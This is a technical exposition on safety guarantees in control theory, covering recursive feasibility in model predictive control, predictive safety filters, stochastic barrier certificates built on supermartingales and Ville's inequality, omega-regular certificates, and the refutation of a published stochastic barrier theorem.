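The car can slow by at most 5 m/s in each one-second step, so the $N$-step planner can handle speeds up to $5N$ m/s if its terminal set is "stopped before the wall". After the first step, the car must be able to stop in the remaining $N-1$ steps, so it can maintain a speed of at most $5(N-1)$ m/s.

| Horizon $N$ | Highest starting speed | Distance needed at that speed | Highest speed the car can hold |
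|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 10 m/s |
| 4 | 20 m/s | 40 m | 15 m/s |
| 5 | 25 m/s | 62.5 m | 20 m/s |

In every row, a car that starts with an admissible plan stays safe forever. The horizon limits which starting states the planner can handle and how well the car performs. With $N=3$, the car never holds a speed above 10 m/s, even if the wall is a kilometre away. At 50 m and 20 m/s, $N=3$ has no admissible plan, $N=4$ requires full braking at once, and $N=5$ lets the car brake as gently as 2.5 m/s² in the first second.

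A larger terminal set removes the speed limit. If $X_f$ contains every state from which full braking stops the car before the wall, a car that starts in any of these states stays safe with even a one-step plan. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, describes the two extremes. A longer horizon adds usable starting states if the terminal set is a single resting point. It adds none if the terminal set is the largest control invariant set, because the usable starting states are then exactly that set.

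The largest set is usually hard to find, so designers start with a small terminal set and let the planner extend it. Fagiano and Teel (2012), in *On generalized terminal state constraints for model predictive control*, let the plan end at any steady state instead of one chosen in advance. This generally allows more starting states for the same computational complexity. The car's terminal set works this way, because the car can stop anywhere before the wall.

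Some planners don't need a terminal set. Suppose a speed limiter holds the car to 20 m/s and the planner uses $N=5$. After the first second of any collision-free plan, the remaining four seconds are still collision-free. If any actions can avoid the wall for those four seconds, full braking can too, and it stops the car within that time. The horizon is then long enough to replace the terminal set, but the designer has to prove this for each system. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) treats the general problem.

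Recursive feasibility doesn't guarantee progress. To ensure it, the terminal cost must fall under the local law by at least the stage cost,

$$V_f\big(f(x,\kappa_f(x))\big)\ \le\ V_f(x)-\ell\big(x,\kappa_f(x)\big)\qquad\text{for every } x\in X_f .$$

The candidate plan's total cost is then at most the previous plan's total cost minus the stage cost of the step just taken. If the stage cost is positive everywhere except at the target, and some technical conditions hold, the system converges to the target.

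### Filtering another controller's actions

A *predictive safety filter* uses the same proof to supervise a controller that may be unsafe. Given a proposed action $u_L$, it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_0-u_L\rVert^2$$

under the same constraints as the planner. The filter therefore permits an action only if some admissible plan starts with it. It doesn't need an explicit barrier function, although it does need a terminal set.

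With $N=5$, a car at 60 m and 20 m/s may drive on without braking, because a second later it will have 40 m left and can still stop. The plan also accounts for the controller holding each action for a full second. At 76 m and 20 m/s, a predictive filter with $N=6$ permits an acceleration of only 3.2 m/s², whereas the continuous-time barrier condition permitted a fatal 4 m/s².

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) develops the method for learned controllers and statistical world models, and relates the model's accuracy to the probability of safety. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies it to a racing vehicle, where the filter is meant to ensure safety under any control signal. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds convergence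 guarantees and demonstrates them on a driver-assistance system that keeps a car on a reference trajectory.

A fixed emergency manoeuvre, like the one used to construct $h$, can also serve as a *backup policy*. Running this policy takes less computation during operation than searching for a plan. The designer adds a *backup set* that the policy keeps invariant. A state counts as safe if the policy would take the system from there to the backup set within the horizon without leaving the safe set. Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, point out that this can exclude many safe states, because the policy that holds the system in the backup set must also bring it there.

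### Joining the plan to a barrier function

Safari and Hoagg's *predicted-flow control barrier functions* let the controller optimise how it reaches the backup set. A list of numbers $\theta$ describes the planned actions over a horizon $T$, for example the action at each of 80 evenly spaced times. The predicted flow $\varphi$ is the trajectory that these actions would produce. The controller keeps two quantities nonnegative:

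$$\psi_m=\min_{\tau\in[\gamma,T]}h_s(\varphi(\tau)),\qquad \psi_t=h_b(\varphi(T)).$$

The first is the smallest safety margin along the plan, and the second is nonnegative when the plan ends in the backup set. $\gamma$ marks the controller's current point in the plan. At each update, a small convex optimisation sets the current action and the rates at which $\theta$ and $\gamma$ change. This improves the plan gradually, whereas ordinary MPC solves a full planning problem at every update.

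Limits on the actions could leave this optimisation without a solution, but $\gamma$ prevents this because the controller can always leave $\theta$ unchanged, follow the existing plan and advance $\gamma$ at the same rate as real time. The rest of the predicted trajectory is then unchanged, so it is still safe and ends in the backup set. If the controller reaches the end of the plan, the system is in the backup set and the backup policy takes over. This argument is the recursive feasibility proof in continuous time, with a horizon that can shrink.

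Safari and Hoagg tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot among 46 round obstacles inside a walled square. Their $h_b$ is essentially the braking car's function, with clearance from obstacles replacing distance to the wall. Each of the 100 trials lasted 20 seconds and used one of ten starting states and one of ten goals.

| Method | Reached the goal | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted-flow barrier functions | 88 | 0 |
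| MPC with a terminal set | 85 | 0 |
| Separate planner with a backup-policy filter | 44 | 0 |
| Separate planner with an ordinary barrier-function filter | 37 | 8 |

The eight violations occurred when the ordinary filter's quadratic program had no solution. MPC reached almost as many goals as the new method, which had the lowest computation time of the four. Most of the other unsuccessful trials ended with the robot stuck somewhere safe. Trials lasting 20 seconds provide little evidence of indefinite safety, which depends on a proof that requires exact knowledge of the robot and its surroundings.

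If $\gamma$ reaches $T$, the original method has no built-in way to return to planning, though Safari and Hoagg describe a practical restart procedure. Their follow-up, *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Non-Control-Affine Systems* (2026), keeps the horizon fixed and smoothly changes the plan into the backup policy when necessary. It also covers systems in which the effect of an action isn't proportional to its size.

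### Bounded disturbances

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the system reaches exactly the state the model predicted. Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the $N=5$ planner chooses the least braking it allows, 2.5 m/s², but a slope reduces the actual braking to 2 m/s². A second later the car is 31 m from the wall at 18 m/s. With braking in one-second steps it needs 33 m to stop, so no admissible plan remains. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the basic proof also doesn't cover errors in estimating the state, constraints that change, or optimisations that the computer doesn't finish.

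If the disturbance always lies in a known bounded set, the designer can restore the guarantee by making the terminal set robustly invariant under the local law and requiring the plan to satisfy *tightened constraints*, which leave enough room for the disturbance to push the system off course. For the car, the planner can again assume the weakest possible braking, 4.5 m/s². The highest starting speed then falls from 15 to 13.5 m/s for $N=3$, and from 25 to 22.5 m/s for $N=5$.

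*Tube* MPC is a general way to compute the room needed. Take a system $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$ with $|w_t|\le 1$, whose state must stay between $-5$ and $5$. The planner computes a disturbance-free path $\bar x_t$ with actions $\bar u_t$, and the controller applies

$$u_t=\bar u_t-\tfrac12(x_t-\bar x_t).$$

The deviation $e_t=x_t-\bar x_t$ then follows $e_{t+1}=\tfrac12e_t+w_t$. If $|e_t|\le 2$, then $|e_{t+1}|\le 1+1=2$, so the deviation never exceeds 2. The planner has to keep $\bar x_t$ between $-3$ and $3$ and leave one unit of action free for the correction. Without the correction, the deviation could grow by 1 at every step and eventually exceed any fixed margin.

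The same one-step check can cover uncertainty about the model. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) requires the terminal set to be invariant for every parameter value the designer considers possible and for every disturbance. *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026) instead builds a terminal set from sampled models and obtains recursive feasibility with confidence of at least $1-\delta$. Whether the set is invariant for the real system doesn't change over time, so the doubt about it doesn't accumulate. The paper also offers a smaller terminal set whose guarantee doesn't carry this doubt.

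A disturbance outside the assumed range can still leave a planner or filter without an admissible plan. For that case, *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) proposes switching to a second optimisation that penalises constraint violations rather than forbidding them, so it always has a solution. It steers the system back toward the states where the original filter works. This limits the consequences of a failure, but the system may be unsafe while it recovers.

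### Noise without a bound

Normally distributed noise can be arbitrarily large. If it acts on the whole state, no bounded set can be robustly invariant, because a large enough disturbance can push the system out from any state. Tightening the constraints to allow for every disturbance would rule out every plan. When a planner replans from each measured state, the system can therefore reach a state with no admissible plan. If the safe set is bounded, the system is certain to leave it eventually.

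*Stochastic* predictive control usually replaces the absolute constraint with a *chance constraint*, which might require at least a 99% probability that the state is safe at each step. Suppose the noise in the tube example is normal with standard deviation 0.5, and the actuators can deliver any correction. The standard deviation of $e_t$ then never exceeds $0.5/\sqrt{1-0.25}\approx0.58$. A margin of 1.34 is enough for 99%, so the planner keeps $\bar x_t$ between $-3.66$ and $3.66$.

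The designer can keep this planner recursively feasible by making it plan from the disturbance-free state $\bar x_t$ instead of the measured state. Noise never changes $\bar x_t$, so the candidate-plan proof still applies to it, while the correction term responds to the measurements. The planner then has an admissible plan at every step, but the real system can still leave the safe set. If the path stays at the edge of its permitted range, the state will be out of bounds in about ten of every 1,000 steps on average. The chance constraint holds at every step, but it does not usefully limit the probability that the system ever leaves the safe set.

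## How can the probability of ever leaving the safe set be bounded?

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at each step separately, so bounding the probability of ever leaving the safe set requires a proof that covers the whole run. A *stochastic barrier certificate* does this with a function $B$ of the state that measures danger. $B$ may rise in some outcomes, but its average over the possible next states must not exceed its current value.

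### Quantities that never rise on average

For example, a reserve of fuel, spare parts or cash might gain one unit with probability 0.6 at each step and lose one with probability 0.4, independently of earlier steps. An empty reserve is unsafe. If the reserve holds 10 units now, its average value at the next step is $0.6\times 11+0.4\times 9=10.2$. This is a *conditional expectation*, the average of the next value over all possible outcomes, given what has happened so far.

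A sequence of random quantities $M_0,M_1,M_2,\dots$ is a *supermartingale* if

$$\mathbb E[M_{t+1}\mid\text{everything up to step }t]\ \le\ M_t$$

at every step. If the two sides are always equal, it is a *martingale*. A gambler's capital is a martingale in a fair game and a supermartingale in a game that favours the house. The reserve is not a supermartingale, because it grows by 0.2 units per step on average. The certificate has to convert it into a quantity that doesn't grow.

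### Three conditions on one function

Suppose the policy is fixed and the world model gives the probabilities of the next state. A function $B$ is a stochastic barrier certificate for the safe set $S$ if it meets three conditions:

1. $B(x)\ge 0$ for every state $x$.
2. $B(x)\ge 1$ for every state $x$ outside $S$.
3. $\mathbb E[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x]\le B(x)$ for every state $x$ in $S$.

The *escape probability*, the probability that the system ever leaves $S$, is then at most $B(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting state.

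*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) calls a set with such a function a *stochastic invariant*. An ordinary invariant set $I$ inside $S$ is a special case. If $B$ is 0 in $I$ and 1 everywhere else, all three conditions hold, and a system that starts in $I$ has an escape probability of zero.

*Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) scales the function differently, with $B$ at most $\delta$ on the starting states and at least $\Delta$ on the unsafe ones, which gives a bound of $\delta/\Delta$. A safety filter can also enforce the third condition by permitting only actions that keep the expected next value of $B$ at or below its current value, provided every safe state has such an action.

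### Why adding up the risks fails

By *Markov's inequality*, a nonnegative random quantity with mean $m$ is at least $c$ with probability at most $m/c$. Suppose for now that the third condition also holds outside $S$. Then the mean of $B(x_t)$ never exceeds $B(x_0)$, so the probability of being outside $S$ at any particular step is at most $B(x_0)$.

To cover a whole run of $T$ steps this way, one would have to add the bounds for all the steps, which gives $T\cdot B(x_0)$. If $B(x_0)$ is 1.7%, the total passes 100% at step 59, and the bound becomes vacuous. Adding also counts the same escape many times, since a system that stays outside $S$ for 50 steps contributes to 50 of the terms.

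The sum of the risks over all time stays finite if the risk shrinks fast enough. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) uses a stronger certificate, for which the probability of failing after time $T$ falls exponentially with $T$. The method finds a time after which the remaining risk is negligible, then analyses the finite period before it separately. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of ever leaving the safe set without requiring the risk to shrink over time.

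### Stopping at the first exit

The third condition doesn't restrict $B$ outside $S$, where it may rise without limit. This doesn't affect the escape probability, which depends only on whether the system ever leaves $S$. Let $\tau$ be the step at which it first leaves, or infinity if it never does. This is a *stopping time*, because the states up to any given step are enough to tell whether the system has left by then. The *stopped process* follows the system until $\tau$ and then stays in the state it has reached. Let $M_t$ be the value of $B$ at step $t$ of this process.

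The third condition keeps $M_t$ from rising on average before the exit, and $M_t$ is constant afterward, so $M_t$ is a nonnegative supermartingale whatever the real system does after the exit. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses this construction to prove an infinite-time bound for systems with neural-network controllers.

*Ville's inequality* covers every such process. A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at $m$ ever reaches level $c$ with probability at most $m/c$. The proof freezes the process a second time, now at level $c$:

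1. Let $\sigma$ be the first step at which $M_t\ge c$. Let $N_t$ equal $M_t$ until step $\sigma$ and keep the value $M_\sigma$ from then on.
2. $N_t$ is also a supermartingale, so its mean is at most $m$ at every step.
3. If $M$ has reached $c$ by step $t$, then $N_t\ge c$. Otherwise $N_t\ge 0$. The mean of $N_t$ is therefore at least $c$ times the probability that $\sigma\le t$.
4. Together, these give $\Pr(\sigma\le t)\le m/c$ for every $t$.
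5. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$. As $t$ grows, the probability of having reached $c$ by step $t$ rises toward the probability of ever reaching it, so the limit obeys the same bound.

The third step applies Markov's inequality once instead of at every time step. This is enough because $N_t$ is still at least $c$ even if the crossing happened long before time $t$.

For the certificate, $m=B(x_0)$ and $c=1$. Every exit from $S$ brings $M_t$ to at least 1, so the escape probability is at most $B(x_0)$. The same argument can start at any later step $t$, so if the system is still safe at that step, its probability of ever escaping is at most $B(x_t)$.

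The proof fails without nonnegativity. In a fair game, a gambler who can borrow without limit will eventually be 100 units ahead with probability 1, even though the gambler's capital is a martingale. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, point out that a designer can therefore turn a barrier function $h$ into a certificate of the form $B=1-h/h_{\max}$ only if $h$ has a maximum, and the distance to an obstacle has no maximum.

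### The reserve example

The reserve has no maximum either, but an exponential function can still serve as its certificate. Let $B(x)=(2/3)^x$, where $x$ is the number of units. It is never negative, and it equals 1 at $x=0$, the only unsafe state the reserve can reach. The third condition holds with equality:

$$0.6\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x+1}+0.4\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x-1}=\left(\tfrac23\right)^x\left(0.6\cdot\tfrac23+0.4\cdot\tfrac32\right)=\left(\tfrac23\right)^x .$$

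If the reserve starts at 10 units, the probability that it ever runs out is therefore at most $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%. With a starting reserve of 35 units, the probability is below one in a million.

These bounds are also the exact probabilities. Let $r$ be the probability that the reserve ever falls one unit below its present level. The reserve either loses a unit at the next step, with probability 0.4, or gains one, with probability 0.6, and must then fall by two, so $r=0.4+0.6r^2$. The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the certificate rules out 1, so $r=2/3$. To run out from 10 units, the reserve must reach a new low ten times, which has probability $(2/3)^{10}$.

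The same calculation applies whenever a gain is more likely than a loss, with 2/3 replaced by the probability of a loss divided by the probability of a gain.

| Probability of a gain | Escape probability from 10 units | Units needed for a risk below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 35 |
| 0.51 | 67% | 346 |
| 0.5 | 100% | no amount is enough |

With even odds the equation becomes $r=0.5+0.5r^2$, whose only solution is 1, so ruin is certain from every starting level, although the average time to ruin is infinite, a classic result that Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) recall in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*. No certificate can therefore give a bound below 1 here. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that a suitable function may not exist in general.

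The reserve with favourable odds has no invariant set inside its safe set, because a long enough run of losses can empty it from any level (10 losses from 10 units, or 1,000 from 1,000). This is consistent with the result of Wu and colleagues that lasting safety requires such a set, because their result assumes a bounded safe set and the reserve can grow without limit. Most of the reserve's risk comes early. At its average rate of growth, it rises from 10 units to 35 in 125 steps, and from there the total remaining risk is below one in a million. If a storage limit capped the reserve at 35 units, a long enough run of losses would eventually occur and empty it.

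### From betting to barrier certificates

Jean Ville developed the mathematics of martingales in his doctoral thesis, *Étude critique de la notion de collectif* (1939). Martingales had entered mathematics in the 1930s as betting strategies, and Ville studied how a player's capital behaves in the long run (Mazliak and Shafer, 2022). His inequality means that someone who starts a fair game with one unit and can't borrow has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 units, whatever their betting strategy and however long they play.

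Harold Kushner's *Stochastic Stability and Control* (1967) used supermartingales to bound the probability that a system leaves a region. Engineers already proved stability with Lyapunov functions, which decrease as a system settles. Kushner instead used functions that decrease only on average.

Prajna and co-authors then combined this approach with barrier certificates. In *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) credit them with introducing the infinite-time version for random systems, based on Ville's inequality. That version is for continuous time, where the third condition requires the expected rate of change of $B$ to be zero or negative.

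### Finishing a task safely

For a system that runs until it finishes a task, a *reach-avoid* certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target set $G$ before leaving the safe set $S$. The bound covers progress as well as safety and doesn't require a deadline.

The methods that Cao and colleagues compare include one that combines $B$ with a second nonnegative function $R$, a *ranking supermartingale*. At every safe state outside the target, the expected value of $R$ must fall by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ per step. Since $R$ can't become negative, the average number of steps before the system reaches the target or leaves the safe set is at most $R(x_0)/\varepsilon$. One of these two events therefore happens with probability 1. The system leaves the safe set before reaching the target with probability at most $B(x_0)$, so it reaches the target safely with probability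 at least $1-B(x_0)$.

Suppose the task is to build the reserve from 10 units to 20. With favourable odds, $R(x)=20-x$ falls by 0.2 per step on average, so the attempt lasts at most 50 steps on average. It succeeds with probability at least 98.3%.

With even odds this method gives no useful bound, because $B$ must cover all later time, including after the task is finished. By symmetry, though, a reserve of 10 units reaches 20 before 0 half the time. Cao and colleagues describe a condition that covers only the time until the task is finished. It uses a function $v$ that is at most 1 on the target, at most 0 outside the safe set, and never falls on average at safe states outside the target. If $v$ is bounded and the run is certain to end, the probability of success is at least $v(x_0)$. For the reserve, $v(x)=x/20$ up to the target gives a bound of exactly 50%.

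A stricter condition removes the need to prove that the run ends. It requires $v(x)$ to be at most $\lambda$ times the expected next value of $v$, for some constant $\lambda$ slightly below 1. After $t$ steps, the runs still in progress contribute at most $\lambda^t$ to the bound, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The resulting bound is slightly lower. With the best function for $\lambda=0.9999$, the even-odds reserve has a certified success probability of 49.5% instead of 50%.

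Cao and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated system whose state must reach a small disc inside a larger one despite random disturbances. The combination of $B$ and $R$ produced no certificate for success probabilities of 15%, 50% or 65%, while the condition with $\lambda$ certified all three.

Other methods use a single function, called a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, that has to fall by a fixed amount or fraction wherever it is below the level for unsafe states and the task is unfinished. These methods require the designer to know a larger set that the system can't leave under any disturbance. Cao and colleagues point out that many systems have no such set apart from the whole state space.

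### Requirements on an infinite run

Other requirements concern the whole run. The warehouse robot should return to DOCK again and again, and a server should eventually answer every request. A requirement is *ω-regular* if a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of memory states, can define which infinite runs satisfy it. This class includes every requirement that can be written in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

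In 2025, two groups published certificates for the probability of satisfying ω-regular requirements, and each described its own as the first. Abate and colleagues add the automaton's memory to the system's state. For example, if the requirement is that the reserve holds 20 units at least once, the memory is a flag that switches on at 20 units and stays on. Every ω-regular requirement then becomes a list of pairs of sets $(A_i,G_i)$. For each pair, the system must visit $A_i$ only finitely many times or visit $G_i$ infinitely many times.

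The certificate consists of a set $I$, a function $V_0$, and one further function $V_i$ for each pair. All the functions are nonnegative, and each condition has its own purpose:

- **Staying in $I$:** $V_0$ meets the barrier conditions with $I$ as the safe set, so the system ever leaves $I$ with probability at most $V_0(x_0)$.
- **Visits to $A_i$ outside $G_i$:** the expected value of $V_i$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$. Since $V_i$ can't become negative, such visits can't continue forever unless something raises $V_i$ again.
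- **Visits to $G_i$:** $V_i$ may rise by up to a constant $M$ on average, which makes further visits to $A_i$ possible.
- **All other states in $I$:** $V_i$ may not rise on average, so only visits to $G_i$ can replenish it.

A run that stays in $I$ therefore satisfies every pair with probability 1, and the whole requirement holds with probability at least $1-V_0(x_0)$.

For the robot that turns back at FAR, the requirement to keep returning to DOCK is a single pair, in which $A_1$ contains all states and $G_1$ contains only DOCK. Let $V_1$ be 2 at NEAR, 1 at FAR and 0 at DOCK. $V_1$ falls by 1 on each step from NEAR back to DOCK and rises by 2 when the robot leaves DOCK, so the conditions hold. In general, such a certificate doesn't set a deadline. A robot could satisfy the requirement even if each trip took twice as long as the one before.

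Abate and colleagues also apply the method to a gambler who starts with 50 units and wins each one-unit bet with probability 0.51. The requirement is that the gambler's capital eventually stays at 100 or more without first falling below 10. They use $(49/51)^{x-9}$ for $V_0$, the reserve's certificate for these odds, shifted by nine units. This gives a lower bound of 80% on the probability of meeting the requirement. A second certificate, for the opposite requirement, gives an upper bound of 81%.

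*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses an automaton that can have several transitions for the same input. Its certificate has a safety part and a progress part, and both must use the same choice of transition. Otherwise, each part might hold for a different choice, with no single choice satisfying both.

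The safety function starts at a negative value $\eta$ and is at least zero in states where the requirement can no longer be met. It must fall by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average, and its change in any step must lie within an interval of length $M$. Under these stronger conditions, the escape probability is at most $\exp(8\eta\varepsilon/M^2)$. For the reserve at 10 units, the function $-x$ gives a bound of 1.8%, and the exact probability is 1.7%.

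Some requirements hold with probability 1 but have no certificate of the kind Abate and colleagues use. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, give the example of a program that counts down from 1, then from 2, then from 3, and so on. Every countdown ends, so the program starts a new one infinitely often. But $V_i$ would have to fall at every step of a countdown and could rise by at most $M$ between countdowns. Because the countdowns keep getting longer, $V_i$ would eventually become negative. Kura and Unno solve this by removing the limit $M$.

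A casino example from Abate and Ichtchenko shows a different difficulty. A gambler bets on a fair coin while solvent, but wins only 40% of the time while in debt (one of the settings the example allows). The gambler is certain to fall into debt, and from a debt of one unit the probability of returning to solvency is 2/3, by the same calculation as for the reserve. Each spell of debt therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of being permanent, so the gambler is solvent only finitely many times. However, the average time in solvency is infinite, whereas a function that fell by $\varepsilon$ at every solvent step would imply a finite average, so no such function exists.

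Abate and Ichtchenko avoid this by splitting the proof in two. One part shows that the gambler is certain to reach debt, without bounding the average time this takes, and the other shows that the probability of returning to solvency stays below 1 by a fixed margin. They prove that, for systems with countably many states, every ω-regular requirement that holds with probability 1 has a certificate of this form. For requirements that hold with lower probability, some certificate gives a bound as close to the true value as desired.

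A computer may fail to find a certificate that exists. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the requirement that certificate functions be nonnegative, and in its experiments this substantially raised the success rate of searches among functions of a fixed form.

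## When does the time horizon come back?

Some systems, such as the reserve with even odds or with a storage limit, are certain to escape the safe set eventually, so no useful infinite-time certificate exists for them. A guarantee for such a system has to be limited to a specified period of time.

### Why escape becomes certain

Suppose that from every safe state, the system has a probability of at least $\varepsilon>0$ of leaving the safe set within the next $k$ steps. Then it is certain to leave eventually. To prove this, divide the run into blocks of $k$ steps:

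1. Whichever safe state the system is in when a block starts, it gets through the block safely with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$.
2. To stay safe for $n$ blocks, it has to get through each of them in turn, so
$$\Pr(\text{safe for } nk \text{ steps})\ \le\ (1-\varepsilon)^n .$$
3. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the escape probability is 1.

Since $B(x_0)$ is an upper bound on the escape probability, every valid certificate then has $B(x_0)\ge 1$ and is vacuous.

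The proof uses blocks because a failure can take several steps. A reserve capped at 35 units can't run out in one step when it is full, but 35 losses in a row empty it from any level. With a 60% chance of a gain at each step, the probability of 35 straight losses is about $10^{-14}$, which is tiny but enough for the proof.

With a constant failure risk of $10^{-9}$ per step, half of all runs have failed after about 700 million steps, or 2.2 years at ten steps a second. The cumulative risk reaches 1% after ten million steps, or less than twelve days.

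The standard case is Gaussian noise on a bounded safe set. One instance is the system from the tube example, $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$, with limits at $-5$ and $5$ and Gaussian noise $w_t$ with mean zero. No controller can do better than aiming for 0 at every step, and even then the system leaves the safe set whenever $|w_t|>5$.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Lowest possible risk per step | Time until half of all runs have failed, at ten steps a second |
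|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | under 6 seconds |
| 1 | 0.00006% | 34 hours |
| 0.5 | $1.5\times10^{-23}$ | 140 trillion years |

Escape is certain in all three rows, but in the last row it does not matter in practice if the model is right. That row relies on the normal curve being accurate ten standard deviations from its centre, where nobody has data to check it.

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023), like the work of Wu and colleagues, ties lasting safety to a region that the system never leaves. If there is no such region, as with additive Gaussian noise, the probability of lasting safety is zero. The uncapped reserve with favourable odds is an exception because its safe set is unbounded. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) notes that, for noisy systems in a bounded region, researchers commonly state the safety probability over a finite horizon.

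A bounded safe set needs such a region because the system can't leave the states where the certificate is lowest. Suppose $B(x_0)<1$ and $B$ takes its lowest value $m$ at some safe state. The average of $B$ after one step from there can't exceed $m$, and no state has a lower value, so the next state must also have the value $m$, with probability 1. States outside the safe set have values of at least 1, which is more than $m$, so the states where $B=m$ form a region inside the safe set that the system never leaves. If the safe set is closed and bounded, every continuous $B$ has such a lowest value. The reserve's certificate, $(2/3)^x$, has none because it keeps falling as the reserve grows.

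*Absorbing sets*, regions that the system never leaves, also complicate the exact calculation. Let $u(x)$ be the probability of staying safe forever from state $x$. It is zero outside the safe set, and at each safe state it equals the expected value of $u$ at the next state. The function $u=0$ always satisfies these equations, and under the block condition above it is the only bounded solution. For the robot that can end in PARKED, the equation at PARKED is $u=u$, so any number satisfies it. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) shows that an earlier condition for a unique solution holds only when that solution is $u=0$. In other cases, a solver has to locate the absorbing sets before it can use the equations to compute the probability.

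### A bound for a stated period

When no infinite-time certificate exists, a designer can let $B$ rise slightly on average. The third condition becomes

$$\mathbb E[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x]\ \le\ B(x)+c\qquad\text{for every safe state } x,$$

with a constant $c\ge 0$. The probability of leaving the safe set by step $T$ is then at most

$$B(x_0)+cT .$$

To prove this, let $M_t$ be the value of $B$ in the process stopped at its first exit, and let $N_t=M_t+c\,(T-t)$. In expectation, $M_t$ rises by at most $c$ at each step, while the added term falls by $c$, so $N_t$ is a supermartingale. It is nonnegative up to step $T$, starts at $B(x_0)+cT$, and is at least 1 at any exit up to step $T$, so Ville's inequality gives the bound. Wu and colleagues describe conditions of this type, known as *c-martingale* conditions, as standard for finite horizons.

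For $B(x_0)=0.01$ and $c=10^{-6}$, the bound grows as follows.

| Steps | Bound on the escape probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 11% |
| 500,000 | 51% |
| 990,000 | 100% (vacuous) |

The simplest choice of $B$ is 0 in the safe set and 1 outside it. Then $c$ is the largest risk of exit in any single step, and the bound adds $c$ for each step. If the risk is $10^{-9}$ at every step, the bound is 70% after 700 million steps, while the true probability of exit is about 50%.

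A better choice of $B$ can keep the bound informative for longer. Suppose the deviation from the earlier predictive control example, $e_{t+1}=\tfrac12e_t+w_t$, has noise of standard deviation 0.5 and limits at $-5$ and $5$. With $B=(e/5)^2$, the expected next value is $B/4+0.01$, so $c=0.01$. If the deviation starts at zero, the bound becomes vacuous after 100 steps. With $B=(e/5)^4$, $c$ falls to 0.00036 and the bound remains informative for about 2,800 steps. Freedman's inequality, which also uses the size of the fluctuations, can give sharper bounds for the same period.

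*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that several finite-time conditions require bounded functions. On an unbounded safe set, this excludes every nonconstant polynomial.

The allowance can also change from step to step. If $B$ may rise by $c_t$ at step $t$, the bound is $B(x_0)$ plus the sum of the allowances. If the sum over all steps is finite, the bound holds without a time horizon.

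### The refuted theorem

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, published a theorem that seemed to avoid the problem altogether. It covered systems in continuous time with Gaussian noise,

$$dx=\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\,dt+\sigma(x)\,dW ,$$

where $W$ is *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path whose change over a period of length $t$ is normal with mean zero and variance $t$. The factor $\sigma(x)$ sets the strength of the noise.

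Clark's *stochastic zero-control barrier function* $h$ is nonnegative on the safe set and zero on its boundary, like an ordinary control barrier function. The controller must keep the expected rate of change of $h$ at or above $-h$, which is the ordinary condition with $\alpha(h)=h$ and the expected rate in place of the actual one. According to the theorem, a system that starts in the safe set stays there forever with probability 1. *Automatica* published the paper in 2021, and at least five later works relied on the result.

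*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem with a very simple example. Let the state be standard Brownian motion with no control, and let $h(x)=x$, so that the safe set is $x\ge 0$. The expected rate of change of $h$ is zero, which is at least $-h$ whenever $h$ is positive, so the condition holds. But a path starting at $x=1$ goes below zero by time 1 with probability 32%, by time 100 with probability 92%, and eventually with probability 1, whereas the theorem gave an escape probability of 0.

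Clark's proof picks a small level $\theta$ and compares $h$ with a simpler process $U$. $U$ stays constant while $h$ is above $\theta$. While $h$ is below $\theta$, $U$ has the same noise as $h$ and drifts downward at rate $\theta$, which is at least as fast as the condition lets $h$ drift downward there. If $U$ never exceeded $h$, a martingale inequality would bound the probability that $h$ drops below any given negative value within a fixed time. This bound goes to zero as $\theta$ does, which would prove the theorem.

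The proof uses induction over the times at which $h$ crosses $\theta$ to show that $U$ never exceeds $h$. It covers the run up to one crossing, then up to the next, and so on. This works only if these steps eventually cover the whole run. A Brownian path that reaches a level crosses it infinitely many times within any period afterward, however short. In their example, So and colleagues show that all the crossing times after the start coincide, so the induction takes infinitely many steps without getting past that moment.

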